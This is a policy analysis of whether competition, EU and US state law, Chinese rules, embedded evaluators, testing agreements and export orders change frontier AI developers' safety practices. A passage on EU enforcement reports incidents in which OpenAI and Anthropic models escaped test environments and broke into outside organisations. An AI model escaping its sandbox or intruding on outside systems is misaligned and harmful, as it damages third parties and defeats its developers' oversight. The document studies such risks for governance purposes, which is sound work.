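In one theory of competition, strong safeguards improve a company's reputation and win cautious customers, so rivals copy them. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". In the other theory, a company that skips safety work can release sooner and charge less, which pushes safer companies to weaken their own safeguards.

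The spread of frameworks fits the first theory, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published one within months of Anthropic's. Anthropic also says that some companies have introduced filters similar to its own against bioweapons. In its current policy, it promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it doesn't commit to delaying a model to do so. But government summits and the prospect of regulation also encouraged companies to publish frameworks, and none of this shows that customers chose a safer model.

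The weaker promises to pause fit the second theory. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In 2024, the analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost.

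However, the leading developers, rather than followers, may be pressuring one another to weaken their commitments. Anthropic's closest competitors include OpenAI and Google, which can match its models within weeks, and Anthropic's explanation concerns speed, not cheaper rivals.

Each theory could be right about different practices. A company can publish a framework or a risk report without falling far behind, whereas a pause gives rivals time to catch up. OpenAI's August pause and its costly monitoring fit neither theory well. They followed an accident and an alarming test result at the company, much as Singapore and China tightened their rules after SARS infections in their own laboratories.

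## Which laws and outside checks have changed what AI developers do?

Laws have more clearly changed what AI developers publish than how they build or release models. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had the highest safety scores. The fastest change came from a US government order that restricted a released model within days. None of these mechanisms reliably reaches the later developers with the weakest practices.

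The table applies the three questions used earlier for laboratories.

| Mechanism | Did practice change? | Did it reach the unwilling? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (EU) law | Some developers updated their frameworks | Yes, if they supply the EU market | Too early: enforcement began in August 2026 |
| US state laws | Some developers updated their frameworks | Yes, if they are large enough | Too early: the first took effect in January 2026 |
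| Chinese rules | Yes for content, with little sign of change for severe risks | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes for content, so far |
| Evaluators inside companies | Too early to tell | No | Too early to tell |
| Government testing agreements | Yes: officials can test some models before release | Only if the company agrees | Depends on the company's consent |
| US order restricting a model | Yes, within days | Yes | Not for long |

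### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models by the amount of computing used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic calculations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research organisation CSIS, puts the two main thresholds at 10²³ FLOPs, where basic duties begin, and 10²⁵, where the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and the heaviest duties begin.

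A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, just over the higher threshold. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk.

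Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test those models, protect them against theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce risks. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

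The Act says little about how to do any of this. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and no leading Chinese developer is on the list.

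A company that doesn't sign the EU code of practice must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

The safety chapter is more specific than most company frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a requirement that a developer's risk tiers be measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. A company whose model has reached the highest tier must therefore define another.

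The Code also requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find suitable experts. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry objected that the requirement went beyond the Act even with these exceptions.

### What EU enforcement has achieved

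The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and have a model taken off the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.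 The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had escaped test environments and broken into outside organisations. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. In November it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

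Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about what the law covers. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models at the time. The counterargument is that the incidents may show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the EU has little power over a model before it goes on sale,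 even though these models harmed outsiders before then.

The Commission also has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. CSIS cites Epoch AI's count of about 18 models above 10²⁵ FLOPs in May 2026, so the unit had about two staff per model.

With so few staff, the AI Office relies heavily on what companies report. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups urge the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers judge what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these judgements as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams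 inside the companies. This would be closer to laboratory inspection than to the review of records that failed to prevent the Lanzhou release.

### Three American state laws

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety, but three states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 came first. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
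|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The framework requirements in California and New York apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and have annual revenue above $500 million. All three laws focus on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident also includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to a single person.

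American fines are much smaller than the EU's. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and California can fine up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002 per cent of revenue, whereas the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion. Bad publicity may matter more to such a company than the American fine.

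These laws turn a company's promises into legal duties. Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex met OpenAI's framework therefore also raised a legal question in California.

But the company still writes the framework and can revise it. A law that punishes broken promises gives lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer promises. Both before and after SB 53 took effect, the leading developers weakened their pledges to pause. The law therefore did not prevent these changes, and it cannot explain all of them.

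The laws are modest partly because stricter versions failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Legislators cut mandatory outside evaluation from the final texts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were the ones that matched what the industry already did. Illinois went further by requiring annual audits, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes as the first that any state has required of large frontier developers.

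### Did the deadlines produce better frameworks?

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, before any of the American laws took effect, so those laws cannot explain why most of the frameworks exist. But the laws may have led companies to expand them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions as the American and European deadlines approached.

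xAI's dates fit this explanation closely.

| xAI's framework | Nearest legal date |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025: first final version | 2 August 2025: EU duties begin |
| December 2025: revision | 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect |
| 30 June 2026: new version takes effect | 2 August 2026: EU enforcement begins |

All three versions came within 33 days of a legal date. About 36 per cent of the days between August 2025 and August 2026 were that close to a legal date, so three randomly chosen days would all be that close about 5 per cent of the time (0.36³ ≈ 0.05). This is suggestive at best, because the 33-day limit comes from xAI's own dates, and a company might also update its framework when it releases a model.

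Meta is a useful comparison because it refused to sign the Code but still published a more detailed framework. Even without signing, it had to show that it complied with the Act. Meta's first framework, however, followed its voluntary promise at Seoul and came six months before the EU duties began.

A fuller document isn't always stricter. xAI's June 2026 version, for example, dropped the numerical limit on dishonesty. The institute found that the updated frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. The deadlines probably improved what developers wrote down, but there is much less evidence that they changed which models developers released.

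### Why does Mistral score last despite EU law?

Mistral is based in France and signed the whole Code, yet it came last in the institute's index. This is partly because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could punish anyone.

Mistral may also have had fewer duties than its signature suggests. The safety chapter is relevant only to systemic-risk models, but a company without such a model can still sign it. If Mistral's models were below the threshold and the AI Office had not designated them as systemic-risk, the Act required little more than documentation and a copyright policy.

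The index could also have missed some of what Mistral did, because the institute relied on public material and a survey that Mistral did not answer. Under the Code, a developer gives its framework to the AI Office and may publish only a summary, or nothing if publication isn't needed to manage the risks.

But secrecy cannot explain everything, because the institute also found that Mistral performed poorly on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run themselves. Its leaders have shown little enthusiasm for stricter precautions. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American safety debate a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said the company would not slow down.

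Mistral's low score is therefore evidence that ten months of unenforced law did little, but it doesn't show that enforcement fails. The next edition of the index will be a fairer test of enforcement because Mistral released its latest model for download in October 2026, after enforcement began (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026).

### Which Chinese rules address severe risks?

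China regulates AI services more directly than the United States does. It requires even unwilling companies to register and complete a security assessment before a public launch. These requirements are closer to a laboratory licence than anything in the American state laws, but they deal mainly with information security and content.

The other measures differ in legal force and in the dangers they address.

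| Measure | Binding? | Does it address severe risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Yes | Possibly, through extra review of some high-risk projects |
| Planned standards for AI agents | Formally voluntary | Partly, mostly near-term failures |
| State-backed AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | No | Yes, including deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse |
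| Scholars' drafts of an AI law | No, only proposals | Yes, in some drafts |

The binding measures address severe risks the least, and only non-binding measures name them. The ethics review measures come closest to being binding rules on severe risks. A draft had required institutions to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit", but Concordia AI reports that the final version removed this loophole. The committee must review a project before it proceeds. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts, and an outside centre that did the first review cannot do the second.

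This resembles the committee review in the American dual-use policy. Its effect will depend on standards that two government institutes plan to write. A committee that considers privacy and fairness but never asks whether a model could help make a weapon would satisfy the rule without addressing the most severe risks.

The standards work is becoming more relevant to frontier AI. In March 2026 the standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260 has also published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight standards. The report concentrates on problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy.

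Tests have lagged behind the documents here too. The government institute CAICT added loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks.

A national AI law could extend China's binding rules to severe risks. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want developers to monitor and reduce "extreme safety risks" throughout a model's life. A group at Nanjing University proposed a shorter law that would leave most details to later regulations. In April, articles in state media argued that it was too early for a unified law. The government has since become more positive about legislation, and ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reports that the economic planning agency promised in November to speed it up.

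Open-weight models are the most important omission, since China's leading developers publish many of them. Two legal scholars at Tongji University found that China lacked adequate ways to assess the risks of these models or track their spread. They proposed a permanent centre to do both, with stricter treatment for more capable models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

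A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators inside a company can see things that an outsider with a finished model cannot, such as how staff use an unreleased model or which test results the company chose not to publish. They could answer some of Martino Lena's questions about when and why testing stopped. It's too early to know whether either company will change a decision because of what the evaluators find.

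A bank cannot dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could decide not to renew the arrangements. If a report delayed a profitable model, the company would have a reason to choose a more agreeable evaluator next time. Illinois's audits will be harder to avoid because the law requires them, though the state still has to find enough qualified auditors.

### Government testing agreements

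In 2026 the US government's CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI had a poor safety record, so the testing isn't limited to the most careful developers. But it is voluntary, and a company can take part without promising to follow the testers' advice.

The White House briefly considered going further after Anthropic's Mythos model showed it could find thousands of software weaknesses by itself. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said officials were studying an order that would allow such models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June created only a voluntary system.

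American and British testers usually can't test Chinese models until they are public. They tested Kimi K3 in July, after Moonshot had released it but before it planned to publish the weights. The testers could have warned Moonshot about their findings, but they had no power to delay the weights' publication. Pre-release testing therefore gives governments earlier access to the leaders' models than to those of later developers, which often have weaker safeguards.

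### Control over buyers, computing and access

Anyone who supplies an AI developer with customers, computing or chips could make safety a condition of doing business, but so far there are more proposals to do this than examples of it.

In the clearest case of pressure from a large customer, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A government could use the same purchasing power to demand better safeguards, but this case gives developers a reason to impose fewer restrictions.

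Cloud companies could refuse to rent computing power to a developer that skips safety tests. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, but the laws that replaced it put no duties on these operators. China's AI industry alliance has focused on cloud companies in its work on OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly there in early 2026. The alliance collects good practice and tests the security of cloud services that run the agent. This work may make agents safer to use, but it doesn't set conditions for training frontier models.

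Chip restrictions have so far depended on who the buyer is. A Chinese developer cannot obtain restricted American chips by adopting better safeguards, so the restrictions give it no incentive to adopt them. A rule that granted access to chips in exchange for inspections would create that incentive, but nobody has introduced one.

The US government has shown that it can restrict a model quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model on national security grounds. CSIS says the 12 June order was narrower and blocked only non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic could not reliably check its users' citizenship. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

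The order came much faster than the biosafety laws that followed the SARS accidents, and it bound a company that had already decided to release its model. But it was an emergency export control, not a safety standard that other developers could prepare to meet, and it did not stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

The order was possible because Anthropic ran the model on its own service. It would have achieved little if the company had already published the weights, and it did not stop Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3 five weeks later.

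### Do these laws burden small developers?

The case against regulation is that compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small companies. If a framework, tests and an audit cost $2 million a year, they would take 0.4 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million but 20 per cent at one earning $10 million. The small company might have to hire lawyers instead of engineers, and large companies would then face less competition. Different deadlines and definitions in each state add to the cost, which is one reason the Trump administration wants a single, lighter federal law to replace state ones.

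These laws already exempt most small developers. A start-up earning $10 million does not have to publish a framework under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In the EU, it has to provide only basic documentation and a copyright policy unless its model is among the most advanced. Large developers had written frameworks before the laws required them, so the extra cost to them is probably modest.

The objection is stronger against audits and detailed testing than against publishing a framework. But a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model any less dangerous. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models and might give the public "a false sense of security". Exemptions for small companies therefore leave out some of the later developers that most need to be covered.

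### Who escapes every mechanism?

A fixed computing threshold tends to cover the first developers to reach a capability but miss later ones, who need less computing to reach it. If the computing required falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOPs would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. A model trained with that amount would be far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. An equally capable model trained a year after that would fall below both.

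Early drafts of the RAISE Act would have addressed this by covering cheaper models trained on a stronger model's outputs, apparently to reach models like DeepSeek-R1, but legislators dropped the provision. California also considered and abandoned a clause that would have let its attorney general report on dangerous developers behind the frontier and propose rules for them. The EU kept a more flexible power, which lets the AI Office designate a model below the threshold. That makes it the best existing tool for regulating a capable follower, if the office learns of the model in time.

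The table shows how unevenly the mechanisms reach different developers.

| Who | EU safety duties | American state laws | Evaluators inside the company | American testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind and xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes, without signing the Code | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | If a model qualifies | If it passes the thresholds | No | No |
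| Leading Chinese developers | If a qualifying model is on the EU market | If they pass the thresholds | No | No |
| A small developer below every threshold | No, unless the AI Office designates its model | No | No | No |
| Someone altering a downloaded model | Usually not | No | No | No |

The EU could fine a Chinese company that offered a qualifying model in Europe, though it might struggle to collect from one with no staff or property there.

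People who download and alter a model are the hardest for laws and outside checks to reach. The EU places light transparency duties on companies that retrain a model and offer it to others, but someone who removes a model's refusals on a private computer doesn't publish a safety framework or admit outside evaluators. Criminal law can punish this person for carrying out an attack, but only after it happens. Any check that depends on the developer's cooperation has to work before the developer publishes the weights.
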